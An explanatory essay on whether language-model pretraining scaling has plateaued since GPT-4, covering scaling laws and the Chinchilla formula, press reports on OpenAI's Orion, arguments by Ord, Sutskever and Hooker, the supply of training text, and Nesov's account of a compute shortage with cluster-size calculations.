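# Whether the scaling of language models plateaus, and why GPT-4-level models could not yet reason at length

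## Scaling laws, base models and reasoning traces

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that predicts text. From about 2019 to 2023, developers improved these models mostly by scaling them, which meant using more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), more training text and more computing power. In September 2024 Vladimir Nesov, a regular writer on the discussion forum LessWrong, called "whether and where LLM scaling plateaus" the crucial question for the next few years. He also wrote that GPT-4-level models could not yet produce long, useful reasoning.

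Nesov was responding to o1, a model that OpenAI had announced a few days earlier. He took it to be about GPT-4's scale, but OpenAI had trained it to work through a problem in writing before answering. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1's scores rose steadily with the amount of this extra training and with the time it spent on each problem, and the limits on scaling this approach differed substantially from the limits on pretraining. For Nesov, o1's importance depended on whether ordinary scaling continued. If it went on for another step or two, larger models might reason at length with very little extra training, which would make o1's method obsolete. If it ran out, the method might be something new to scale in its place.

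### Pretraining and the training that follows

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the network predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text and code. An automatic procedure adjusts the network's parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The resulting network, trained on trillions of tokens in recent cases, is called the base model.

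A base model continues text, which may not help the person who typed it. Given a quiz question, it may well add a second question instead of an answer, because lists of questions are common on the web. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI addressed this in GPT-3 with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI first trained GPT-3 on examples of good answers written by contractors. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs from the model, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict which output a person would prefer. Finally, the language model trained on about 31,000 prompts, with the reward model's score as its reward. People preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A model's usefulness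 can therefore change a great deal with little or no further pretraining.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward model with an automatic check of the answer. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly published models. A response earned 10 points if a program could confirm that it was correct and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty that grew as the model drifted from its starting point. Training used roughly 30,000 prompts, made up of mathematics problems with known answers and instructions where a program could test whether the model had complied. Adding the reward model's scores to the check made the results worse. RLVR raised scores on the kinds of task it targeted but did not always raise the average across all tests. OpenAI said when it announced o1 that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, but not what earned the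 reward, so it is a reasonable guess, but only a guess, that o1 was trained this way.

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while it works towards an answer. Writing it helps because the network does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. If a problem needs more computation than that, the model can't solve it in a single step, but it can spread the work over many tokens and read its intermediate results.

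A longer trace can help a model reason, but it also takes more inference compute, which is the computation used to run a model rather than train it. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP (single arithmetic operations) per parameter per token, and about a third of that is the forward pass, which a model also runs to write text. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore uses about 140 billion FLOP for every token it writes, and a trace of 30,000 tokens takes at least thirty times as much compute as a trace of 1,000. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord found that reasoning training had taught one model to make productive use of traces up to 30 times as long, at 30 times the price per use.

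*Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the entire training sequence as pretraining followed by elicitation, in which the later stages draw out abilities the base model already has. Researchers dispute this claim about reinforcement learning. Nesov left room for the possibility that heavy reinforcement learning instils abilities that the base model did not have to any useful extent.

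### Log-perplexity

Judging whether pretraining is still improving requires a measure of how well a base model predicts text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the standard measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token. It does the same for each of the other tokens, given the text before it. Averaging the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities gives the log-perplexity, which most papers call the loss.

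Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 5% after "I", "like" 20% after "I really", and "chocolate" 2% after "I really like". The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 3.00, 1.61 and 3.91, and the loss is their average, 2.84. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero. No model can reach zero on real text, because the same words can have different continuations, such as "cheese" instead of "chocolate" in this sentence.

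Developers measure a model's loss, or log-perplexity, on text that they have kept out of the training data. Source code is generally more predictable than prose, so we cannot tell which of two models is better by comparing one company's loss of 0.9 on code with another's loss of 1.9 on web pages. OpenAI lists this among the obstacles to using the measure across companies. It also notes the more basic limitation that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do but does not lower its log-perplexity at all.

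### The Chinchilla formula

A scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a model's loss to its size, the amount of training data and the compute. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that the loss fell as a power law in each of these, as long as the other two were not limiting it. This means that multiplying one of them by a fixed factor always shrinks the loss by the same proportion. Wolfe points out in *Scaling Laws for LLMs* that papers nearly always plot these laws on logarithmic axes, where they look like straight lines, and that the same curves drop steeply and then flatten on ordinary axes. This difference in appearance seems to cause much of the confusion about plateaus.

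The version that most later discussion uses comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to about 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and it shrinks as N grows. The term B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

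Training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training text should grow in about equal proportion, and that most large models of the time were too big for the text they had seen. They tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, against 60.0% for Gopher. Surveys such as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still cite the resulting rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, noting that it minimizes loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards.

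We can see what the formula implies by starting with Chinchilla and multiplying its compute by ten twice. Each time, parameters and tokens both grow by a factor of about 3.16.

| | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9e23 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 10 times the compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 5.9e24 | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |
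| 100 times the compute | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9e25 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

Before rounding, the first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.072 and the second by 0.051. A third would lower it by about 0.036. Each step removes about 29% of the remaining loss above the floor E, so each reduction is smaller than the last. The typical (geometric average) probability that the model gives to the correct token rises from 14.4% to 15.5% to 16.3%, and the floor corresponds to about 18.5%. The second step also uses ten times as much compute as the first. Anyone who expects equal improvements from equal multiples of compute will see a slowdown even if the law holds perfectly.

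Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph and fitted the formula again. The original constants were off for two reasons. The fitting program had stopped too early, which Hoffmann's team confirmed, and the original paper had rounded the exponent on data from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflated the data term by about 13% at typical sizes. The new estimates are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. With these, the losses in the example become 1.97, 1.92 and 1.89, so the gains still shrink. The new constants also agree with the 20-to-1 rule, whereas the original ones implied about 70 tokens per parameter.

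The change in E, the floor, matters more for whether scaling plateaus. Two fits to largely the same experiments gave floors of 1.69 and 1.82. The difference of 0.13 is about as large as the total gain from a hundredfold increase in compute in the table. So although the formula predicts the next step or two well, it is a poor guide to how much improvement is left in total. OpenAI says it does not know the floor for its own evaluation text either.

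The formula may also be unreliable for much larger models for other reasons. The last row of the table describes a model more than forty times larger than any in the original experiments, and Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs of curvature in their results, which they left for later work. They also checked the rule only for training that uses each piece of text once. They estimated that a model with a trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens, and if a developer cannot find that much good text, the data term no longer shrinks as predicted.

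Still, scaling predictions were good up to GPT-4. Wolfe recounts that OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to much smaller training runs, some with a ten-thousandth of the compute, and used it to forecast GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy. OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems. This second forecast is more surprising because the formula doesn't connect the loss to any particular ability.

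### What "plateau" can mean

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord separates the scaling laws from the usefulness of scaling. He calls the laws smooth and long-lasting, and evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". In OpenAI's 2020 experiments, cutting the loss from 6 to 3 took about a million times as much compute. He adds that AI's real-world effects may grow much faster than the technical measures, so scaling could be profitable even if it reduces loss inefficiently. Elsewhere, Ord also distinguishes both from the yearly growth in training compute. People who say that scaling has plateaued may therefore mean the scaling laws, the usefulness of scaling, or the growth in training compute.

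A plateau in loss would mean that larger training runs no longer reach the loss that the scaling law predicts. Developers could settle whether this has happened by publishing their models' loss against training compute, but they seldom do.

A plateau in value would mean that scaling further adds too little useful ability to justify its cost. Benchmarks, prices and customers' choices are all relevant evidence, but none measures this cleanly.

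The size of training runs can plateau for reasons unrelated to how well scaling works, such as a shortage of chips or electricity.

Loss, value and model size can easily plateau at different times. In the table above, the loss follows the law exactly, but a company might still decide that a reduction of 0.05 is not worth ten times the money. Value would then plateau, and perhaps size, while loss kept falling. OpenAI argues that as models approach the floor, smaller gains in log-perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. In that case, the loss curve would flatten while the value of each step rose. The argument is coherent but hard to check, because nobody knows where the floor is. A company could also believe that the next step would pay for itself but lack a large enough data centre to take it. OpenAI's o1 showed that reasoning training can sharply improve a model's ability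 even if the base model's loss stays the same, so fast progress in products is not enough to show that pretraining is still producing gains.

Forethought gives the training compute of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 as roughly 4e21, 3e23 and 2e25 FLOP, or about 70 times more with each generation. A tenfold increase is only a little over half of such a step on a logarithmic scale. By the earlier pattern, then, a model with ten times GPT-4's compute should fall well short of a new generation, which could easily feel like a plateau to people who had waited two years for it.

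There are three competing accounts of what happened after GPT-4. The first is that the scaling of base models has plateaued. Ord writes that the most important trend in modern AI "came to an end", and press reports of struggling laboratories suggested the same in late 2024. Nesov argues instead that scaling paused because the next real step needed computing power that did not yet exist, and that it resumes as the data centres arrive. Others hold that much of the progress that used to come from larger base models now comes from reasoning training and longer inference.

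## The case that base-model scaling has plateaued

In November 2024, twenty months after GPT-4's release, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported within about a week of each other that AI companies were disappointed with the newest large models they were training. The newsletter Platformer brought the three reports together in *AI companies hit a scaling wall*. Until then, mostly long-standing critics of language models had said that scaling had stalled, but now the claim seemed to come from inside the laboratories.

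### The reports of November 2024

The Information reported on Orion, which OpenAI was training as its next flagship model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff in May that he expected it to be significantly better than the previous flagship. Some employees who had used or tested Orion said it beat earlier models, but by a much smaller margin than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. One said it was better at language tasks but might be no better at coding. *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?*, in the newsletter Obsolete, also noted The Information's point that Orion might cost more to run than OpenAI's other recent models, which would make a small improvement harder to sell.

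Bloomberg confirmed that Orion had fallen short of expectations. Three people with knowledge of the matter told Bloomberg that Google's next version of Gemini was not meeting internal expectations either. Bloomberg also reported that Anthropic's schedule for releasing Claude 3.5 Opus, its largest model of that generation, had slipped. Three unnamed sources told Reuters about delays and disappointing results at several laboratories trying to outdo GPT-4.

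The executives publicly disputed that scaling had plateaued. Altman posted "There is no wall". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a co-author of OpenAI's 2020 scaling paper, said on a podcast that scaling would probably continue, though he admitted he was relying only on past experience.

These reports are decent evidence of a plateau in value but very little evidence of a plateau in loss. Almost everything in them about the models' performance comes from unnamed sources. Those sources still deserve some weight, since some had used the model and three newsrooms heard much the same thing. But the published accounts don't include loss, benchmark scores or training compute. The employees were comparing Orion with the company's hopes and with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, with roughly ten times GPT-4's compute. That is well short of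 a full generation's increase, so a smaller jump was to be expected.

*Scaling Laws* (Patel, Nishball and colleagues, 2024), published a month later by the research firm SemiAnalysis, gave a contrary account. Patel and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus and that it performed well, but that Anthropic chose not to release it. Instead, they wrote, Anthropic used Opus to write training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help score Sonnet's answers during reinforcement learning. Sonnet improved significantly while costing about the same to run. They also called the story of Orion's failure inaccurate. But they named no source for their account of Opus, so outsiders have to weigh it against an earlier account that also relied on unnamed sources.

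The two stories about Opus can both be true. Even if SemiAnalysis is right that Opus turned out as well as the scaling trend implied, Anthropic still decided that its largest model was not worth selling at the price it would have had to charge. Ord counts this sort of decision in favour of a plateau, since he thinks pretraining stalled partly because very large models are hard to serve economically. Patel and colleagues count it against a plateau, because customers received the benefit of the large model through the small one. Their reading seems better for Opus if much of the gain really carried over to Sonnet, but nobody outside Anthropic can check that.

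They also pointed to spending. Amazon was preparing 400,000 chips for Anthropic at an estimated cost of $6.5 billion, and Meta was planning a two-gigawatt data centre, so people with access to the unpublished results evidently still wanted more computing power. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company that had given up on larger base models would still want the chips for reinforcement learning or for serving customers.

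### Sutskever's change of mind

The best-known convert to the plateau view is Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence. He had probably done more than anyone to persuade the industry that scaling would work. Reuters paraphrased him as saying that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. It quoted him directly as saying that "we're back in the age of wonder and discovery once again" and that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever".

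Sutskever argues that a laboratory could for some years get a better model simply by enlarging the last one, but now needs a new idea about what to scale. In 2025 he called the new period an "age of research" and doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. His claim is about the value of further scaling, and he has not said that the loss stopped following the scaling law. He still expects researchers to need large computers to test their ideas.

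Sutskever saw OpenAI's results until he left, and he was contradicting the position that made him famous, so his testimony deserves some weight. But as Obsolete pointed out, his new company had far less money than its competitors, and it would benefit if investors believed that money alone no longer determines who has the best model. Amodei had the opposite incentive, since Anthropic was reportedly raising billions of dollars while he defended scaling.

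*Is AI progress slowing down?* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl, makes four main points, the first of which is that it was premature to declare model scaling dead. The three are often critical of the industry's claims, and here they objected to how quickly insiders had switched from one story to another. They argued that insiders have an incentive to say what suits their commercial interests, and "have a track record of doing so" (quoted in the programmer Simon Willison's 2024 post on the essay). That is a reason to discount Sutskever's pessimism as well as Altman's optimism.

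They also doubted that disappointing products reveal much about a model's abilities. A model may be capable of a task but fail too often to be left unsupervised. They compared this to a food delivery app that works 80% of the time. Application developers were also well behind what existing models could do. If this is right, a larger model could be considerably more capable and customers might hardly notice, so weak demand for it would be poor evidence that scaling had stopped working.

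They also expected longer inference to help mainly on tasks with a clear correct answer, such as mathematics and programming. A model that translates badly into a rare language because it has never seen the idioms can't work them out by thinking for longer. Reasoning training would not replace a better base model for abilities of this kind, which makes a pretraining plateau more serious, if there is one.

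### The rising cost of each gain

Ord bases his argument on published scaling laws rather than leaks. OpenAI's 2020 experiments found that loss was proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05. In Forethought's essay, Ord inverts this relationship. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of the accuracy. The training data required grows as the 11th power, and the number of parameters as the 13th.

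With a power of 20, cutting the loss by 10% takes about 8 times the compute, and each further 10% cut takes 8 times as much again. The multiplier grows for reductions of equal absolute size. Going from a loss of 3.0 to 2.5 takes 38 times the compute, and going from 2.5 to 2.0 takes a further 87 times. Ord adds that the curve in the later Chinchilla paper bends away from a straight line on logarithmic axes, which means that the compute required rises faster than any power law. A floor on the loss would have this effect.

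Ord cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that training compute was growing about fourfold a year, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together these amount to a twelvefold annual increase in effective compute. But he argues that better algorithms reduce the compute needed at every point on the curve without making the curve less steep. After a year of such progress, each further 10% reduction in loss would still need nearly three times as much real compute.

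One objection to the cost argument is that the curve was just as steep between GPT-2 and GPT-4, when scaling impressed nearly everyone. Ord answers that developers then had plenty of room to spend more. Training runs in 2020 were so small that a large company could afford to make them thousands of times bigger, and people such as Sutskever and Amodei saw that the possible benefits would justify it. This explains why the same law can make scaling look attractive at first and too expensive later, but not when that change comes. If a sufficiently good model could do more than half of all human work, as Ord allows, even a vast training run might be a bargain. The cost argument therefore needs separate evidence about how fast developers are enlarging their runs and what they get in return.

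Ord offered some of this evidence nearly three years after GPT-4's release. He estimated that frontier pretraining compute had grown more than tenfold a year in the earlier period and less than threefold a year since. He also thought that each tenfold increase had become less useful. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's leading model at that time had used only about twice GPT-4's training compute in total. OpenAI had built GPT-4.5 with ten times GPT-4's compute, but was disappointed with it and soon withdrew it. Elon Musk's xAI had trained a model with even more compute, which Ord ranked about fifth. He concluded that pretraining scale was contributing roughly half as much to AI progress as it had before GPT-4. He called this at least a temporary slump, and possibly a permanent one.

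We can check the estimate of a halving against the compute figures for the GPT series. From GPT-2 in early 2019 to GPT-4 in early 2023, training compute rose about 5,000-fold, which is about eightfold a year, or 0.9 tenfold steps a year. Threefold annual growth is 0.48 steps a year. This slowdown would account for the halving even if each tenfold step helped as much as before. If each step also helps less, as Ord believes, the yearly benefit from scaling has fallen by more than half.

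So Ord could be wrong about the value of each step and still be roughly right overall, and much of the slump would disappear if training runs started growing quickly again.

Ord's claims about a plateau concern the growth of training runs and the practical return on each one. He thinks the scaling laws may well hold, and would not be surprised if the curve had no kink at all. By scaling he means only adding more chips, so a better base model built at the same scale with better methods would not count against his claims.

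### The supply of text

Ord suggests that each step may have lost value because developers have already trained on all the books and are left with material such as Reddit comments. This is a version of the most common explanation for a plateau, that good training text is running out.

Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, GPT-4's estimated compute corresponds to about 8 trillion tokens. A model with ten times as much compute, like Orion, would need about 26 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public text written by people was around 300 trillion tokens. They expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued.

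These numbers make it unlikely that OpenAI ran out of text to train Orion, but the quality of that text could still have been a problem. Patel and colleagues wrote that developers had used up sources such as textbooks and documentation, and that most of what remained was of lower quality. OpenAI employees and other researchers told The Information that the company was making up for the shortage with synthetic data (text written by models), and that this made Orion resemble older models in unwelcome ways.

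In reply to the data argument, Nesov estimates that text becomes a serious constraint only at around 6e27 FLOP, or 300 times GPT-4's compute. If so, a shortage of text does not explain what happened in 2024, but it could become a problem fairly soon. In *Slowdown After 2028*, he calculates that a data centre under construction for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, would have 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 2026, enough to pretrain a model with about 4e27 FLOP. He estimates that frontier training systems grow about 3.55-fold a year, a rate at which going from 4e27 to 6e27 FLOP would take about four months. The table applies the Chinchilla rule to each of these cases.

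| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Text needed at 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2e25 | 8 trillion tokens |
| Ten times GPT-4 | 2e26 | 26 trillion |
| Nesov's figure for the Abilene site in 2026 | 4e27 | 115 trillion |
| Nesov's estimate of where text binds seriously | 6e27 | 141 trillion |
| A run using the whole estimated stock once | 2.7e28 | 300 trillion |

Real models may need much more text than this. Developers often train a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, put this overtraining at up to 100 times the Chinchilla optimum for frontier models. (This is the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, not Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis.) If they mean 100 times as many tokens per parameter, a run with a given amount of compute needs ten times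 as much text. A run of 4e27 FLOP would then need more than a quadrillion tokens, well beyond the estimated stock. Developers could instead train larger models on less text, but those models would cost more to run, which was one of the complaints about Orion.

There is more data outside the public web. Patel and colleagues estimated that Meta alone had about 100 times as much data as the public internet, if the company could lawfully use it, and that video could supply quadrillions of tokens. These totals don't measure how much a model would learn from a token of video compared with a token of good prose.

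Better selection can also help developers train better models on a fixed stock of text, and Patel and Han tried to measure by how much. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a publicly available recipe for building a model, from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's, and a public body of training text. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 1e19 FLOP. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because they could not simply compare the losses of models trained on different text.

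At the largest budget, the improvement in training text from 2019 to 2025 reduced the compute needed to reach the same performance by a factor of 12.0. The improvement in model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, since adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores.

The factor of 12 seems to come from better text rather than more of it. By the 20-to-1 rule, a run of 1e19 FLOP needs only about 6 billion tokens, and even the 2019 collection had about 9 billion. The later collections came from scrapes of the whole web and went through much more sophisticated filters, including classifiers trained to predict which pages would improve a model. This is encouraging for anyone worried about the supply of text, since it shows how much careful selection helped.

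But the experiment used about a two-millionth of GPT-4's training compute, and Patel and Han doubt that the result carries over directly to large models. Bad text takes up capacity that a small model needs, while a large model has room to learn almost anything useful. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so the developer of a large model would have to repeat it dozens of times, which works worse than using a bigger, messier collection. Patel and Han also caution against dismissing the work on model recipes, because much of its value lay in making very large training runs possible.

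Their finding can also support the plateau view. If pretraining has improved mainly through better data, a shortage of data threatens the main source of progress, because selecting from a fixed collection can improve it only so far. Patel and Han say that pretraining progress would stall if synthetic data added little, although they have no particular reason to expect this and did not test it. They also report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested much past work on training data was trial and error that automated researchers could take over. In that case, selection might improve faster than it has so far.

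### The view in 2026

*On the Slow Death of Scaling*, an essay by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, is the fullest recent statement of the plateau view. She argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. She had already asked whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), a paper about rules for models trained with more than a certain amount of compute.

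Hooker's main evidence is that small recent models beat much larger old ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, reports that Hooker found the same pattern across two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. Hooker credits techniques that add little training compute, including instruction tuning, chain-of-thought reasoning, training on human preferences and distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

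Comparing parameter counts exaggerates the difference, because a small model may have trained on more text. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion. Llama 3 8B therefore used about a fifth of Falcon's compute, although it has less than a twentieth of the parameters. The Chinchilla formula still predicts a lower loss for Falcon (1.88) than for Llama (1.95). Hooker's example therefore holds up in part, because something other than size and quantity of text must have put the smaller model ahead. The likely explanation is better data and training methods.

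This does not show that scaling has stopped working. Testing that would require changing only the model's size while keeping the data and methods the same. Meta did roughly this with Llama 3, and the 70-billion-parameter version was clearly better than the 8-billion one. Distillation also complicates her argument, because it requires a large model for the small one to learn from. If SemiAnalysis is right about Claude 3.5 Opus and Sonnet, some impressive small models exist because a developer first trained a big one.

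Hooker's other main point is that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss. Many abilities improve irregularly with scale, and researchers often fit curves to too few models to forecast them well. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's pass rate on programming problems, so such forecasts are sometimes possible, but this is one success on one kind of task. Her position is compatible with loss continuing to fall as predicted, because the plateau she describes is in the value of scaling. She expects more from inference compute, better synthetic data and better ways for people to work with AI than from additional parameters.

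The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that publishes an expert assessment every five years, reached a similar conclusion in November 2026. The first of the panel's twelve main findings, as listed by Smith (2026) in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, is that scaling drove the chief advances in generative AI over the past five years but is "running into data and compute constraints", and that the frontier is shifting towards reasoning and inference. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, the panel is concerned about a shortage of new, high-quality data and the excessive cost of compute for frontier models, and expects progress to depend more on smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning.

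These are reasons to expect a plateau in the size of training runs, and perhaps in their value. Neither implies that a larger run would fail to reach the loss the scaling law predicts. Hooker was one of the panel's twelve members, so the AI100 report is not fully independent support for her essay. But the panel also included people with quite different backgrounds, such as Peter Norvig, a co-author of the standard AI textbook.

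The panel's last finding is that AI progress over the past five years was unprecedented, and that the next five should be just as surprising if the pace continues. Earlier in the year, the Stanford institute that runs AI100 wrote in its *2026 AI Index Report* that "AI capability is not plateauing." The two reports are consistent because the AI Index was describing what finished systems can do, while the AI100 panel was describing the limits of one way of improving them.

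## The case that scaling paused while computing power caught up

Nesov and Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, attribute most of the slowdown that Ord describes to a shortage of hardware. They think nobody could have released a much larger base model in 2024, because no company had a cluster (a set of chips connected to work on one job) big enough to train it. If they are right, we can learn little from the models of 2024 about what another hundredfold increase in compute would do.

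### From chips to training compute

The total compute of a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip, the fraction of that speed the run achieves, and the length of the run in seconds. *Slowdown After 2028* uses 40% for the fraction and three and a half months, or about 9.2 million seconds, for the length.

In 2024, several companies had clusters of about 100,000 H100s, Nvidia's main AI chip at the time. An H100 can do about 1e15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so a cluster that size has a peak speed of 1e20 operations a second. At 40% of peak, or 4e19 a second, it does 3.7e26 FLOP in three and a half months. Nesov's figure is slightly lower, at about 3e26, or 15 times GPT-4's compute. The table repeats the calculation for the other clusters he discusses.

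| Cluster | Chips | FLOP per second per chip | Power | Compute in 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's, 2022 | 24,000 A100 | 3e14 | 20 megawatts | 2.6e25 |
| One Microsoft building in Arizona, around the start of 2024 | 32,000 H100 | 1e15 | 50 megawatts | 1.2e26 |
| The largest of 2024 | 100,000 H100 | 1e15 | 150 megawatts | 3.7e26 |
| Abilene, 2026 | 450,000 Blackwell | 2.5e15 | about 1 gigawatt | 4.1e27 |

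The result for GPT-4 is a little above the usual estimate of 2e25 FLOP. The rumoured number of chips ranges from 20,000 to 25,000, and the run may have been slightly shorter than assumed, so this is about as close as we could expect.

The number format makes a bigger difference. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026) assumes that developers now pretrain their largest models this way. A three-month run would then use 2e26 FLOP on the second cluster in the table and 6e26 on the third. Outsiders mostly don't know which format a company used, so estimates for closed models after GPT-4 can easily be off by a factor of two.

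### Two years near GPT-4's scale

Nesov estimates that probably no training cluster before 2024 was larger than about 30,000 H100s. That limited models to roughly 1e26 FLOP, or five times GPT-4's compute, and most developers stayed well below the limit. Epoch AI puts both GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8e25 FLOP and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 3.6e25, all less than twice its figure of 2.1e25 for GPT-4. Nesov says OpenAI's competitors caught up in 2024. A company that had never had a cluster as large as GPT-4's, or trained a model on one, could not match GPT-4 immediately, however much it spent.

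He also argues that one to two years pass between the decision to build a training system and the resulting progress in AI. OpenAI pretrained GPT-4 in 2022 and released it in March 2023. When the press reported a plateau in November 2024, some of the 100,000-chip clusters had been running for months, but nobody had yet released a model that needed one. The first two, xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, came out in February 2025.

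OpenAI had trouble finding enough chips in one place even for GPT-4.5. Amin Tootoonchian, its chief system architect, said that it needed more compute and "that compute was not available as part of one cluster". Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes him as saying that OpenAI therefore had to train across several clusters, which required changes to the software it had used for GPT-4. This is the best direct evidence for the shortage, since it comes from someone who had to work around it. The shortage was not absolute, though, because OpenAI did manage to train the model.

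Larger models were also hard to run. To write a token, the chips must read the model's parameters from fast memory, and a server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes of it. A developer can spread a model over several servers, but each token must pass through them in turn, which slows the output. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* concludes that a model must fit on two such servers to write at up to 80 tokens a second. If the parameters fill half the memory and take half a byte each, the model can have at most 1.3 trillion. Nesov calculates that the best use of 2e26 FLOP would have been a model with 4.2 trillion parameters, even if only an eighth of them were active for any one token.

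Nvidia's later GB200 racks have 14 terabytes of fast memory each, and a pair of them can serve a model with about 27 trillion parameters at the same speed. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 before these racks were available in quantity, and charged 15 times as much for input tokens as for GPT-4o's and 10 times as much for output tokens. Ord makes the same point about cost, but Nesov expected better hardware to remove much of the problem within a year or two.

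### Half of OpenAI's chips for one run

Josh You argued that a much larger training run would have taken up too many of OpenAI's chips. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, he estimated that the company had around 500,000 GPUs (the type of chip used for most AI work) at the start of 2025. A training run of 1e27 FLOP, about 50 times GPT-4, would have needed at least 200,000, and probably more. OpenAI would have had to use around half its chips for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible". By one estimate, 44% of its compute was going to inference, so a run of this size would have left almost nothing for experiments.

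According to the same article, a hundredfold increase over GPT-4 would require 800,000 H100s. This comes from multiplying GPT-4's 25,000 A100s by 100 and dividing by three, because an H100 is about three times as fast. The figure is higher than the other one partly because a hundred times GPT-4 is 2e27 FLOP, twice the size of the other run, and partly because dividing by three leaves out the extra speed of 8-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, 200,000 H100s would take nearly five months to do 1e27 FLOP.

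A year later, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave better figures for OpenAI's fleet, based largely on the electrical power the company had disclosed. Epoch counts in H100-equivalents, so an older or slower chip counts as less than one. The last two columns below show how much of the fleet a run of GPT-4's length would have taken, using the same division by three.

| End of year | OpenAI's fleet (H100-equivalents) | Power | Run with 10 times GPT-4's compute | Run with 100 times |
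|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 103,000 | 0.2 gigawatts | 81% of the fleet | 8 times the fleet |
| 2024 | 386,000 | 0.6 gigawatts | 22% | 2.2 times the fleet |
| 2025 | 1,743,000 | 1.9 gigawatts | 5% | 48% |

To have a large model ready for 2024, OpenAI would have had to start training it around the end of 2023. At that point, even using ten times GPT-4's training compute would have taken four fifths of its chips for three months, and using a hundred times as much was impossible. This shortage seems to me enough to explain why OpenAI had no much larger model in 2024. The explanation is much less convincing by the end of 2025, when a run of 1e27 FLOP on 200,000 H100s would have used only about 11% of OpenAI's chips.

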